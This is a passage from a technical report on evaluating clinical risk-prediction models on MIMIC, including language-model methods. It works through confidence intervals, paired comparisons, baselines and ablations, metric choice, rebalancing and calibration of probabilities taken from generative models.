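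Another approach is to test on records released after the model's training ended. MIMIC-IV added the stays from 2020 to 2022 in July 2024, so a model with an earlier training cutoff cannot have learned them from MIMIC. If it scored much worse on these stays than on those from 2017 to 2019, memorisation or the pandemic could explain the difference. The notes collection doesn't cover the new stays, so this test works only for structured data.

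Johnson and colleagues also withhold some patients as an internal test set. In November 2022 they removed 15,748 patients (about 5%) from the public release, and they changed the selection two months later. But these patients had been in earlier public versions, so a model trained on an old copy may have learned from their records.

### How much chance can move a score

Even with a perfect split, another sample of patients from the same hospital would give a slightly different AUROC. The Hanley–McNeil formula estimates the standard error (SE), the typical size of this variation:

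SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)}

Here A is the AUROC, n₁ is the number of positive cases and n₀ is the number of negative cases. Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the probability that two random positive cases both score higher than one random negative case. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the probability that one random positive case scores higher than two random negative cases. The 95% confidence interval is A ± 1.96 × SE.

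The 48-hour benchmark's mortality test set has 374 deaths and 2,862 survivors. For an AUROC of 0.86, A² is 0.7396, Q₁ is 0.7544 and Q₂ is 0.7953. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.12, 5.5 and 159.3, which sum to 164.9. Dividing this by 374 × 2,862 and taking the square root gives an SE of 0.0124, so the interval extends about 0.02 either way. This is close to the intervals Harutyunyan and colleagues got by resampling the test set.

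The third term is by far the largest, and after the division it is roughly (Q₂ − A²)/n₁. The uncertainty therefore depends mainly on the number of deaths rather than the total number of patients. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many deaths.

| Test set | Cases | Positive cases | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48-hour benchmark, mortality | 3,236 | 374 | 0.86 | ± 0.02 |
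| Sui and colleagues, mortality, using the count in their table | 1,006 | 312 | 0.856 | ± 0.03 |
| Sui and colleagues, mortality, using the 12% in their text | 1,006 | 121 | 0.856 | ± 0.04 |
| Datta and colleagues, readmission | about 2,300 | about 92 | 0.845 | ± 0.05 |
| Small test set | 200 | 17 | 0.90 | ± 0.10 |

The last row matters for language models because ClinicRealm tests on only 200 patients. With 17 deaths, a measured AUROC of 0.90 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.80 to nearly 1. Increasing the number of survivors to 10,000 without adding deaths would barely narrow this interval.

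Researchers can also evaluate a model without setting aside a test set. Martin, Riley and colleagues (2021), in *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*, predicted in-hospital death using data from the first day of MIMIC-III ICU stays. They trained a model on all the patients, then repeated the training on 100 random resamples. For each resample, they measured how much better the new model scored on that resample than on the original data. They then subtracted the average difference from the first model's score.

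The AUROC was 0.74 both with 28,859 patients and with a random 2,590 of them, but the interval widened from 0.73–0.75 to 0.71–0.76 in the smaller sample. The method uses every patient for both training and testing, but it needs 100 extra rounds of training, which is easy for logistic regression but takes a very large amount of compute for a large language model.

None of these intervals accounts for the drop in performance when a model is moved to another hospital, which averages 0.037 and so exceeds the benchmark's margin of 0.02. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. The benchmark's hourly deterioration task has 523,208 test predictions, but they come from at most 5,070 patients, and one hour of a stay closely resembles the next. Treating each hour as a separate patient would make the interval far too narrow. Resampling whole patients avoids this problem.

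### Comparing two models on the same patients

Two models' scores on the same patients tend to rise and fall together, and the standard error of the difference takes this into account:

SE of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the two models' standard errors, and r is the correlation between their AUROCs across samples. On the 48-hour benchmark, the best LSTM's AUROC was 0.022 higher than logistic regression's. If each model has an SE of 0.0124 and they were tested on different patients, r is 0 and the margin of error on the gap is ± 0.034, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If they were tested on the same patients and r is 0.8, the margin shrinks to ± 0.015 and the LSTM's lead is clear.

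The correlation is probably lower when one model uses notes and the other uses measurements, since they will make errors on different patients, and pairing would then help less. Pairing also can't make up for a very small test set. With 200 patients, 17 deaths and a correlation of 0.8, two models with AUROCs near 0.90 would still need to differ by about 0.06 to be told apart.

A paired comparison requires both models' predictions for every test patient, so a baseline score copied from another paper isn't enough, even if it was computed on the same patients.

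Some leads are too small to be meaningful even in a paired comparison. PathCare's mortality AUROC on MIMIC-III was 0.0014 higher than that of the next-best model, a simple recurrent network with attention. Even with 312 deaths and a correlation of 0.9, the margin of error on that difference would be about ±0.013. On MIMIC-IV, an older model, RETAIN, scored higher than PathCare (0.866 compared with 0.859), although Sui and colleagues write that PathCare consistently outperforms the baselines.

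A fixed test set also becomes less reliable as more teams use it. Suppose twenty equally good models are tested on the benchmark's 3,236 stays, with a correlation of 0.8 between any two of their scores. The best will score about 0.01 above their average by chance alone. Harutyunyan and colleagues encourage researchers to use the test data as rarely as possible.

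## Baselines and controls: measuring what a language model adds

To tell whether a language model contributed to a method's high AUROC, researchers need to know what the score would have been without it. They use two kinds of comparison. A *baseline* is another method for the same task, such as boosted trees or an LSTM, and shows whether the new method is worth choosing. A *control*, which many papers call an ablation, is the new method with one ingredient removed or spoiled to test whether that ingredient matters. A method can beat every baseline because it had more information about each patient or was tuned more carefully, which a good control can reveal.

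### One addition, four different gains

Datta and colleagues added the output of their fine-tuned language model, which reads doctors' notes, to the structured data that an ordinary classifier receives. These are the AUROCs for death in hospital on MIMIC-III:

| Classifier | Structured data only | With the language model's output | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced random forest | 0.860 | 0.876 | 0.016 |
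| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.866 | 0.890 | 0.024 |
| Neural network | 0.829 | 0.890 | 0.061 |
| XGBoost | 0.835 | 0.920 | 0.085 |

The same addition raises XGBoost's score five times as much as the random forest's. Comparing the best classifier in each column gives a gain of 0.054, but comparing against the study's logistic regression, which scored 0.624, would give a gain of almost 0.30. Logistic regression scored 0.848 on the 48-hour benchmark with 17 variables, so although the cohorts differ, 0.624 probably reflects a poor setup more than the limits of the method. The study's logistic regression also scored 0.463 for readmission, which is worse than guessing.

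Each row of the table is a control that removes the language model's output, and with it the information in the notes. Giving the classifier word counts from the same notes instead would show how much of the gain requires a language model.

### Tuning can decide the winner

Oufattole, Bergamaschi and colleagues (2024) argue in *MEDS-Tab* that a gain over a baseline means little unless readers know how well the baseline was built and tuned. They looked at 12 papers on patient histories from three recent conferences. Ten included a baseline trained on a table of summary features, and all ten used hand-picked features.

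Their software automates this work. For every code in the record, it calculates summaries such as counts and averages over several stretches of the patient's history, then searches for the XGBoost settings and features that work best. On MIMIC-IV it reached an AUROC of 0.708 for 30-day readmission, while Gupta and colleagues' XGBoost reached 0.742 with code counts alone. The cohorts differ, so even a carefully automated baseline has to be run again on the patients of each new study, and the lower score doesn't show that richer features do harm.

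Language-model methods can suffer from a poor setup too. Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tokenization for Clinical Time Series*, compared two ways of giving MIMIC-IV events to a transformer, the type of network that most language models use. One learns a vector for each code from scratch. The other takes the vector from a language model that has read the code's description. An earlier benchmark had ranked the description method last, but descriptions were missing for 75% of the codes, and the researchers had used only one small language model. The new study changed one of these choices at a time:

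| Source of the code vectors | Death in hospital | Death in ICU | Death within a year of discharge | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small clinical encoder, weights updated | 0.695 | 0.643 | 0.711 | 0.611 |
| Small clinical encoder, frozen | 0.725 | 0.728 | 0.811 | 0.656 |
| Large clinical encoder, frozen | 0.762 | 0.756 | 0.829 | 0.695 |
| Learned from scratch | 0.823 | 0.785 | 0.842 | 0.699 |

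Supplying the missing descriptions made almost no difference. Freezing the small encoder raised the AUROC for death after discharge by 0.10, a larger gain than most papers in this field claim for a new method. Learned vectors still scored higher on all four tasks. Al Attrach and colleagues put the remaining gap at about 0.01. That matches the table for death after discharge and readmission, but the table shows gaps of 0.06 for death in hospital and 0.03 for death in the ICU.

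### tEHR and its baselines

tEHR seems to point the other way, since it replaces codes with words and beats models that use codes. Gupta and colleagues ran both baselines and controls on the same patients, so it is possible to see where most of its lead comes from.

tEHR continues Mistral-7B's next-token training on records written out as text, then fine-tunes it with a linear classifier for each of four MIMIC-IV tasks: death in the ICU and in hospital, predicted on entry, and return to either, predicted on leaving. One patient-level split, with 80% of patients for training and 10% each for validation and testing, serves every model.

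An event written as text takes a median of 7.4 Mistral tokens, much more than the same event written as a code. At that rate, tEHR's limit of 16,000 tokens holds about 2,160 events, close to the 2,048 that the code-based transformer accepts. Gupta and colleagues kept only the most recent events that fit both limits and gave the same events to each model, except for two baselines with shorter limits. BioClinical ModernBERT accepts at most 8,192 tokens, about half the text, and CLMBR-T, a code model pretrained on 2.57 million other patients, accepts at most 496.

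| Model | Input | ICU mortality AUROC | 30-day hospital readmission AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| tEHR, Mistral-7B | text | 0.887 | 0.775 |
| tEHR, Qwen3-8B | text | 0.870 | 0.764 |
| Transformer | codes, with values and times in ranges | 0.866 | 0.765 |
| CLMBR-T, fine-tuned | codes, shorter history | 0.861 | 0.762 |
| BioClinical ModernBERT | text, shorter history | 0.824 | 0.766 |
| tEHR, Qwen3-0.6B | text | 0.822 | 0.759 |
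| XGBoost | code counts | 0.817 | 0.742 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on the prompt | text | 0.811 | 0.724 |
| Mistral-7B, zero-shot | text | 0.559 | 0.528 |

For ICU mortality, tEHR leads the zero-shot model by 0.328, XGBoost by 0.070 and the code-based transformer by 0.021. The largest gap is mainly due to training on labelled cases, which every model in the table except the zero-shot one had.

tEHR's lead over XGBoost also needs correcting, because XGBoost received the same events without their measured values. Gupta and colleagues tested a version of tEHR without numerical values. It scored 0.851 for ICU mortality, which reduces the lead from 0.070 to 0.034. For hospital readmission, the lead falls from 0.033 to 0.010. XGBoost also lacked the order of events, so the language model may account for even less of the difference.

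The transformer on codes is the most informative baseline because it had the values (grouped into ranges), the order of events and its own pretraining on the same patients' histories. Mistral-7B leads it by 0.021, with a margin of error of about ±0.011 by the Hanley–McNeil formula, given 715 ICU deaths in the test set and an assumed correlation of 0.8 between the models, so the lead is probably real. But the similar-sized Qwen3-8B leads the same transformer by only 0.004, and the smaller Qwen3 model is well behind it, so the result supports Mistral-7B more than language models in general.

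There is much less to gain from a better model on hospital readmission than on ICU mortality. Scores for the trained models in the main comparison range from 0.708 to 0.775 on readmission and from 0.737 to 0.887 on mortality. Five quite different models, including tEHR with Qwen3-8B, score between 0.764 and 0.766 on readmission, and tEHR with Mistral-7B scores 0.009 higher than the best of them. With 11,480 positive cases, that gap is larger than chance would explain, but a hospital might not notice it.

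CLMBR-T nearly matched tEHR on hospital mortality, with an AUPRC of 0.328 compared with 0.333, even though it had a short history and only 79.4% of the MIMIC-IV events could be translated into codes in its vocabulary. BioClinical ModernBERT might also have done better with a lower learning rate, since the one chosen appears to be the lowest of the three that Gupta and colleagues tried.

### What happens when the words lose their meaning

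The controls test whether tEHR's lead comes from knowing what the words mean. Take one event, a lactate measurement of 4.6. The invented examples below show what each version of the method would receive:

| Version | What the model receives | ICU mortality | ICU readmission | Hospital mortality | Hospital readmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tEHR | Lactate 4.6 | 0.887 | 0.794 | 0.932 | 0.775 |
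| No elapsed times | Lactate 4.6, without "2 hours" before it | 0.887 | 0.794 | 0.931 | 0.772 |
| No values | Lactate | 0.851 | 0.759 | 0.913 | 0.752 |
| Scrambled descriptions | Sodium 4.6 | 0.791 | 0.705 | 0.869 | 0.728 |
| Meaningless identifiers | X7Q2 4.6 | 0.766 | 0.702 | 0.873 | 0.736 |
| Bare codes | one new token for the lactate code | 0.772 | 0.703 | 0.871 | 0.766 |

Removing elapsed times had almost no effect on tEHR, and Al Attrach and colleagues found the same with their transformer. Removing values made tEHR worse on all four tasks, but it made Al Attrach and colleagues' model less accurate only for deaths, with no significant loss for readmission.

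Corrupting the event descriptions hurt performance more than removing the numbers. When meaningless identifiers replace the descriptions, the input still shows that the same test was repeated five times, but not that it was a lactate test. When the descriptions are scrambled, the text still looks like a medical record, but events carry the names of other events of the same type. The score for predicting ICU mortality fell by about 0.1 or more in both cases, so fluent medical language is not enough without the correct descriptions.

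These two controls may exaggerate the effect. Gupta and colleagues seem to have shuffled the descriptions separately for each patient, among the events that patient had. If so, "sodium" could stand for lactate in one patient and potassium in the next, and no model could learn what it meant. Shuffling this way would remove the identity of the event as well as the meaning of the word. The identifiers stay the same across patients, but a language model has to learn each one as an unfamiliar combination of tokens. Gupta and colleagues also don't say whether they repeated the continued pretraining on the altered text. If they didn't, the model would be at a further disadvantage, because it had adapted to the real descriptions and saw the identifiers only during fine-tuning.

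The version with bare codes is meant to rule out model size as the explanation for tEHR's performance. It uses the same seven-billion-parameter Mistral model and both training stages, but represents each clinical code as a single new token. It scores 0.772 on ICU mortality, 0.115 below tEHR, so a large model alone is not enough to match tEHR. Gupta and colleagues conclude that knowledge of word meaning also contributes to tEHR's performance.

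That conclusion is reasonable, but 0.115 is a poor estimate of the contribution. The ordinary transformer, trained from scratch on codes, reached 0.866. Mistral did much worse with codes, so the codes themselves can't be what held it back. More likely, it never learned to use them well. MIMIC-IV has about 15,000 codes in this study, and each new token starts with a vector that means nothing to the rest of the model, which can adapt only through small LoRA corrections. Pretraining Mistral on codes took 5.45 hours on one GPU, compared with 85.11 for tEHR and 96.11 for the transformer. Shorter code sequences explain much of the difference, but at 7.4 tokens per event the expected time would be about 11 hours. The new vectors may have needed longer training or different settings.

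Gupta and colleagues also write that the drop was similar on the other tasks. For hospital readmission it was only 0.009.

Another experiment in the same study better isolates the effect of word meaning. Gupta and colleagues changed only the code-based transformer's starting vectors for its codes, deriving them from a language model's representations of the code descriptions. The ICU mortality score fell from 0.866 to 0.843 and the hospital mortality score from 0.911 to 0.897, while both readmission scores rose by 0.005 or less. The change should have helped if the transformer had lacked word meaning. The result agrees with Al Attrach and colleagues' finding that vectors from descriptions do not beat learned ones.

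The evidence therefore supports the claim that a pretrained language model predicts much better when its input consists of words it saw in pretraining, but not the broader claim that word meaning improves prediction. The advantage of such a model over a well-trained model that uses codes is at most about 0.02 for deaths and 0.01 for readmission.

The training stages matter as much as the text input. For in-hospital mortality, replacing the fine-tuned Mistral's written answer with a linear classifier raised the AUROC from 0.786 to 0.900, and continued pretraining raised it further to 0.932. Without that pretraining, tEHR scored below the code-based transformer on three of the four tasks.

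The best argument for text may be that it makes models easier to move between hospitals, which has little to do with AUROC. Hospitals use different codes for the same condition, so a code-based model can use another hospital's records only after their codes are mapped to its own. CLMBR-T lost a fifth of the events in this mapping, and Gupta and colleagues found no usable mapping for a private UK dataset with 241,000 codes. tEHR needs only the codes' descriptions, and it scored highest on that dataset in predicting pancreatic cancer, but this involved training a new model on the UK data. Nobody has yet trained tEHR on the Boston data and tested it unchanged at another hospital, where text ought to have its greatest advantage.

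### Notes joined to measurements

tEHR gives a language model the same events that its rivals receive as codes. An older line of work adds new information, by joining clinical notes to the measurements of the 48-hour benchmark.

In *Using Clinical Notes with Time Series Data for ICU Management*, Khadanga, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) first predicted in-hospital death from measurements alone, using an LSTM that reached an AUROC of 0.844. Adding the notes from the same 48 hours raised the score to 0.851 when they averaged the vectors of all the words, and to 0.865 when they used a small convolutional network, which detects short phrases. They excluded patients without notes, so the scores are not comparable with the benchmark's own, but the comparison between their models is fair. None of these models contained a language model in today's sense.

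Deznabi, Iyyer and Fiterau (2021), in *Predicting in-hospital mortality by combining clinical notes with time-series data*, replaced the convolutional network with a clinical version of BERT:

| Input | Text model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | none | 0.835 |
| Measurements and first note | convolutional network | 0.867 |
| Measurements and first note | clinical BERT, not fine-tuned | 0.851 |
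| Measurements and first note | clinical BERT, fine-tuned | 0.873 |
| Measurements and all notes | clinical BERT, fine-tuned | 0.899 |

The total gain is 0.064. Adding one note with the older text model accounts for 0.032 of it, switching to fine-tuned BERT for 0.006, and adding the remaining notes for 0.026. With roughly 250 deaths in the test set, a difference of 0.006 could easily be due to chance. On this reading, nearly all the improvement came from the information in the added notes.

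That argument has a gap because Deznabi and colleagues did not give the convolutional network all the notes. Khadanga and colleagues had done so by joining the notes into one long document, and got 0.865, no better than the 0.867 from a single note. BERT read each note separately and averaged the results, and may have used the extra text better. Part of the 0.026 could therefore come from the language model, or just from reading the notes one at a time. The clinical BERT had also been pretrained on all MIMIC-III notes, including those of the test patients.

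In *On the Importance of Clinical Notes in Multi-modal Learning for EHR Data*, Husmann, Yèche and colleagues (2022) tested the information explanation more directly by adding one type of note at a time. Nursing notes and radiology reports helped, but doctors' notes didn't. Doctors' notes should have helped most if notes were useful only because a doctor's summary presents the measurements in a form that is easier for a network to use. Husmann and colleagues concluded that notes help by describing things the measurements leave out, such as what a scan showed.

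This is good evidence, but doctors' notes are much rarer in MIMIC-III than nursing notes, so they could do less to improve the average score. Husmann and colleagues reply that their model concentrated on a few notes rather than on the most common type, but this doesn't show how it would have used doctors' notes if every patient had had them.

Their study again shows that the size of the gain depends on the baseline. Their model reached 0.871 with notes, which is 0.016 more than their own transformer without notes but only 0.009 more than the 0.862 they quote for the benchmark's LSTM.

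*Multimodal Prompt Learning with Irregular EHRs for Robust Monitoring of Critical Care* (2026) still uses this design, combining the 17 benchmark variables with up to five notes from the first 48 hours on both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. The notes add different information in the two databases, because the only MIMIC-IV notes from those hours are radiology reports. A smaller gain on MIMIC-IV would therefore be weak evidence against the method.

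### LLM4EHR: a language model used only in training

Li and colleagues' LLM4EHR uses a language model only to train a network that reads measurements. The trained network makes predictions from measurements alone, so it has no more information about the patient than an ordinary network would. This is an unusual way to separate the effect of the language model from the effect of extra information.

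During pretraining, the method divides each ICU stay into stretches of five hours. For each stretch t, BioClinical ModernBERT turns a written summary of drug orders, infusions, oxygen settings and measurements into a vector zₜ, and the network turns the measurements into a vector vₜ. Training reduces this quantity:

−log [ exp(sim(vₜ, zₜ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(vₜ, zₛ)/τ) ]

Here sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, the sum runs over the other stretches s of the same stay, and τ is a constant. The quantity is small when a stretch's measurements match their own summary better than the other summaries, so the network learns which patterns of blood pressure and oxygen tend to go with which treatments. It also learns to predict the next measurements, and another term keeps stretches with similar summaries close together.

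The controls for the 48-hour mortality task on MIMIC-IV take this apart:

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same type of network, no pretraining | 0.844 |
| Pretrained on measurements only | 0.847 |
| Matched to summaries, without the similarity term | 0.863 |
| Full LLM4EHR | 0.870 |
| Full method, general ModernBERT as the language model | 0.850 |
| Full method, RoBERTa as the language model | 0.838 |

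Pretraining on measurements alone added almost nothing, so the gain depends on the summaries. Most of the gain also seems to require a language model trained on medical text, because the general ModernBERT, which is the same size as the clinical version and used the same summaries, produced a gain of only 0.006 over the network without pretraining. The summaries contain drug orders and other events that the network without pretraining never received, even in training, but this added information seems unlikely to explain most of the improvement. This is the clearest evidence among these studies that the language model itself contributes something.

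The gain also depends on τ, and disappears when τ is 0.5 instead of 0.02, with the score dropping to 0.844. Li and colleagues chose 0.02 because it did well on the prediction tasks, but they chose the settings of the competing pretrained methods by their pretraining loss. If they had tuned those methods on the prediction tasks too, the best of them, which scored 0.857, might have come closer.

The medical encoders may also benefit from training on text from the same hospital. LLM4EHR scored 0.864 with Clinical-Longformer and 0.848 with the general Longformer. *BioClinical ModernBERT* (2025) notes that Clinical-Longformer's extra training text was MIMIC-III notes. Some of those notes could describe patients who are also in MIMIC-IV, so the higher score could reflect familiarity with the Boston hospital's patients and abbreviations rather than medical knowledge. Li and colleagues also tested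 LLM4EHR on data from the 2012 PhysioNet challenge, where its lead over the network without pretraining shrank from 0.026 to 0.017, but those patients came from MIMIC-II and therefore from the same hospital.

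## Ranking, thresholds and calibration

Even with a fair baseline and a clean test set, the choice of metric can change which model scores best. AUROC depends only on ranking, but accuracy, F1 and the Brier score can also change when every forecast goes up or down. This matters especially for language models, because a small change in the prompt's wording can raise or lower all of a model's forecasts without improving its ranking.

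### A useful model with a worse accuracy

If 100 of 1,000 admissions end in death, a model that predicts survival for everyone has an accuracy of 90%, but it finds no deaths and its F1 is zero. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) point out in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* that the same model would reach 99% if only 1% of patients died. On the original 1,000 admissions, a second model that flags 70% of the patients who die and 15% of those who survive has an accuracy of only 83.5%, even though a hospital could act on its warnings.

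Here is the second model in cohorts with three different death rates. Its AUROC is the average of its recall and specificity because it outputs only yes or no.

| Death rate | Accuracy | Accuracy of predicting survival for all | F1 | AUPRC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 84.7% | 98% | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.775 |
| 10% | 83.5% | 90% | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.775 |
| 30% | 80.5% | 70% | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.775 |

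The model separates deaths from survivors equally well in every row, but F1 and AUPRC rise steeply because precision rises with the death rate. Neither metric can therefore be compared across cohorts with different death rates. Dividing AUPRC by its chance level makes a single value easier to read but still doesn't allow such comparisons, because the ratio also changes with the death rate, falling from 3.3 in the first row to 1.9 in the last. A perfect model's ratio would fall from 50 to 3.3.

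Accuracy also treats a missed death and a false alarm as equally bad. In a review of 32 performance measures, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should come from the consequences of each error. A threshold of 0.1 means accepting up to nine false alarms for each patient correctly flagged. *Net benefit* builds that trade-off into the score, where t is the threshold:

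net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / number of patients

With 10% deaths and a threshold of 0.1, the second model's net benefit is (70 − 135/9)/1,000 = 0.055, while flagging everyone or nobody gives zero. If a false alarm did as much harm as a correct warning did good, the threshold would be 0.5 and the same flags would have a net benefit of −0.065, which matches the model's 6.5-point shortfall in accuracy against flagging nobody. Whether the model is worth using depends on how the harm of a false alarm compares with the benefit of a correct warning, and accuracy weights the two equally.

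F1 is the only one of the review's 32 measures that fails both tests: whether the correct probabilities get the best expected score, and whether the measure either leaves out the costs of errors or accounts for them properly. In Van Calster and colleagues' example of an ovarian cancer model, recalibration brought the probabilities closer to the observed frequencies but made accuracy and F1 worse. F1 also depends on which outcome is treated as positive. In the cohort with 10% deaths, the second model has an F1 of 0.46 for predicting death and 0.90 for predicting survival.

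### Errors near the top of the list

Many papers report AUPRC because they consider it more suitable than AUROC when deaths are rare. Harutyunyan and colleagues give that reason for including it in the 48-hour benchmark. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute it by writing the two measures in the same form:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

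AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of FPR(t)/F(t)

Both averages are over the patients who died, with t set to each patient's score in turn. FPR(t) is the share of survivors who score above t, F(t) is the share of all patients who score above t, and π is the death rate. Few patients score above a high t, so F(t) is small there and a false alarm near the top of the list lowers AUPRC more than one further down.

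The ten invented patients from the start of the report show the effect. B survived but ranks just above C, who died, and D survived but ranks just above E, who died. Swapping either pair raises the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.90. Swapping B and C, the higher-ranked pair, raises the AUPRC from 0.76 to 0.87, while swapping D and E raises it only to 0.81.

This suits a hospital that has ten home visits to offer and cares only about the patients with the highest scores, but not one that mainly wants to avoid missing a death, because the patients it would miss have low scores. How rare deaths are doesn't determine whether it is suitable.

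AUPRC can also favour one group of patients over another. In a simulation with two groups whose event rates were 5% and 1%, McDermott and colleagues repeatedly chose the change that most improved the overall AUPRC. The ranking improved mainly in the 5% group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it got worse in the 1% group. On real data, the effect was clearer when the groups' event rates were far apart. In MIMIC-III, medical patients die far more often than patients admitted for scheduled surgery, so selecting models by AUPRC could produce one that has improved mostly for medical patients.

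AUROC and AUPRC always rank two models the same way if one model's curve is never below the other's. If the curves cross, the two metrics can disagree. Precision-recall curves are also imprecise when the sample is small and the classes are unbalanced (*Resolving power*, 2023), as in a test set with 17 deaths.

### Rebalanced training data

Because deaths are rare, some teams rebalance the training data by discarding survivors, duplicating deaths or creating synthetic deaths until the two classes are the same size. Rebalancing keeps the order of the patients the same but multiplies the predicted odds of death by about (1 − π)/π, where π is the true death rate. If 10% of patients die, the odds are multiplied by 9, so a risk of 2% becomes about 16%, 10% becomes 50%, and 40% becomes 86%.

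Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested the effect of rebalancing on logistic regression, using data from 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without rebalancing. The forecasts were about right on average without rebalancing, but rebalancing made the log-odds too high by 1.3 to 1.5, close to the 1.4 that the formula gives for the 19.2% malignancy rate in the training data.

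Rebalancing raised recall at a threshold of 0.5 from about 30% to around 70%, but lowering the threshold on the original model to 0.192 had much the same effect. In simulations with 24 combinations of sample size, number of inputs and event rate, there was no evidence that rebalancing systematically improved AUROC. These results cover only logistic regression. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* describes later work on other algorithms, in which resampling sometimes appeared to improve ranking but often made models predict too many events.

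Rebalancing the test set is a separate problem, and worse for readers. It leaves AUROC roughly unchanged but raises F1 and AUPRC, as the lower rows of the first table show. This is probably why ClinicalBERT's AUPRC for readmission looked so high.

### Getting a risk from a model that writes text

Unlike a trained classifier, a generative model outputs words rather than a number, so researchers have to decide how to turn its answer into a risk. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt for each of the two usual methods. In the first, the model writes its best guesses with a percentage for each, and the researcher uses the percentage. In the second, the model is told to answer with only the number of an option, and the researcher uses the probability the model gave to that token.

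For a yes-or-no outcome, the second method normally rescales the probabilities of the two permitted answers:

score = P(death word) / (P(death word) + P(survival word))

If a model gives 0.54 to "dies", 0.36 to "survives" and the remaining 0.10 to other tokens, the score is 0.54/0.90 = 0.60.

Written numbers create ties because a model asked for a percentage is likely to give a round one, and AUROC counts a tied pair as half right. Yes-or-no answers create the most ties. If the ten invented patients had been labeled only "high risk" (A, B and C) or "low risk" (everyone else), the AUROC would have been 0.76 instead of 0.86, even with the same underlying risk estimates. Answer probabilities can take almost any value, so they rarely tie unless rounded.

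Bentegeac (2025) found that token probabilities predicted whether a model had answered a medical exam question correctly better than its stated confidence did. That is some evidence for using token probabilities, but confidence in an exam answer is different from a patient's risk of dying. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) provides evidence against their calibration. Models could often state the correct probability when asked, but their next-token probabilities didn't reflect it and tended to favor whichever outcome the prompt mentioned first. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) also warn, in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, that next-word probability is not pre-test probability, which is the chance of a disease before any test result.

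The threshold is a further difficulty, because each model has its own tendency to say yes. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, asked four open models whether 768 women had a high or low risk of developing diabetes:

| Model | Flagged among those who developed diabetes | Flagged among those who did not |
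|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 98% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 51% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% | 53% |

All four models flagged at least half of the women who stayed free of diabetes. Yet a simple classifier trained on the models' internal vectors reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83, about as good as conventional methods on the same data. The vectors contained the information needed to rank the women, but the models' default answers made poor use of it.

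Telling the model how costly each error is did not reliably fix this when Liu and colleagues tried 11 cost ratios in three phrasings. Raising the cost of a missed case should produce more "high" answers, and raising the cost of a false alarm should produce fewer. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing behaved this way. Even a sentence saying that the two errors cost the same moved every model towards "low". It is safer to take a score from the model and set the threshold outside it.

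The extraction method can also confound comparisons between open and closed models. Companies' APIs often don't provide answer probabilities, so part of any gap may come from how the researchers obtained each model's risk estimates.

### Similar patients, random patients and the note alone

Zhan and colleagues ran the best test of how these problems affect prompting on MIMIC. They studied *dynamic few-shot prompting*, which retrieves similar past patients and puts their notes and outcomes in the prompt before the new patient's note. An earlier glioma study by Anil and colleagues found that the method raised one model's AUROC from 0.742 to 0.813. But that comparison changed the wording of the prompt, the presence of examples, and their similarity to the patient all at once.

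Zhan and colleagues used discharge summaries to predict death within 90 days of discharge. Their dataset had 14,164 MIMIC-IV records of patients with 11 types of cancer, all discharged alive. In 2,282 records (16.1%), the patient died within 90 days, with rates ranging from 6.5% for breast cancer to 27.4% for pancreatic cancer. The test set had 5,666 records and 912 deaths. The main model, Qwen3-8B, had to answer POSITIVE for survival or NEGATIVE for death, and the score was the rescaled probability of NEGATIVE.

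Two prompts contained only the patient's note. One used the original study's wording, which did not explain what the two answers meant. The other matched the wording of the few-shot prompt, which defined both answers and asked the model to consider tumour progression, symptoms and response to treatment. The remaining prompts added five similar patients, five random ones, or the five similar ones with their outcomes shuffled among them. These are averages over the 11 cancers:

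| Prompt | AUROC | AUPRC | Accuracy | F1 | Brier score | Predicted to die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note alone, original wording | 0.828 | 0.451 | 46.9% | 0.362 | 0.504 | 69% |
| Note alone, matched wording | 0.858 | 0.561 | 75.1% | 0.513 | 0.227 | 36% |
| The same scores, fitted threshold | 0.858 | 0.561 | 86.5% | 0.434 | 0.227 | 9% |
| Five random examples | 0.809 | 0.477 | 82.7% | 0.483 | 0.145 | 18% |
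| Five similar examples | 0.818 | 0.487 | 82.8% | 0.472 | 0.144 | 18% |
| Similar examples, outcomes shuffled | 0.825 | 0.515 | 83.2% | 0.494 | 0.138 | 18% |
| Survival for everyone | 0.500 | 0.164 | 83.6% | 0 | 0.164 | 0% |

Ranking was no better with similar examples than with random ones. The pooled difference in AUROC was 0.006 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.018), well within the margin of 0.03 that Zhan and colleagues set before the test. Both kinds of example gave a lower AUROC than the note alone, by 0.034 for similar examples and 0.043 for random ones. Shuffling the outcomes made no detectable difference, but this was a weak test because 48% of patients had five neighbours with the same outcome, so shuffling left their examples unchanged.

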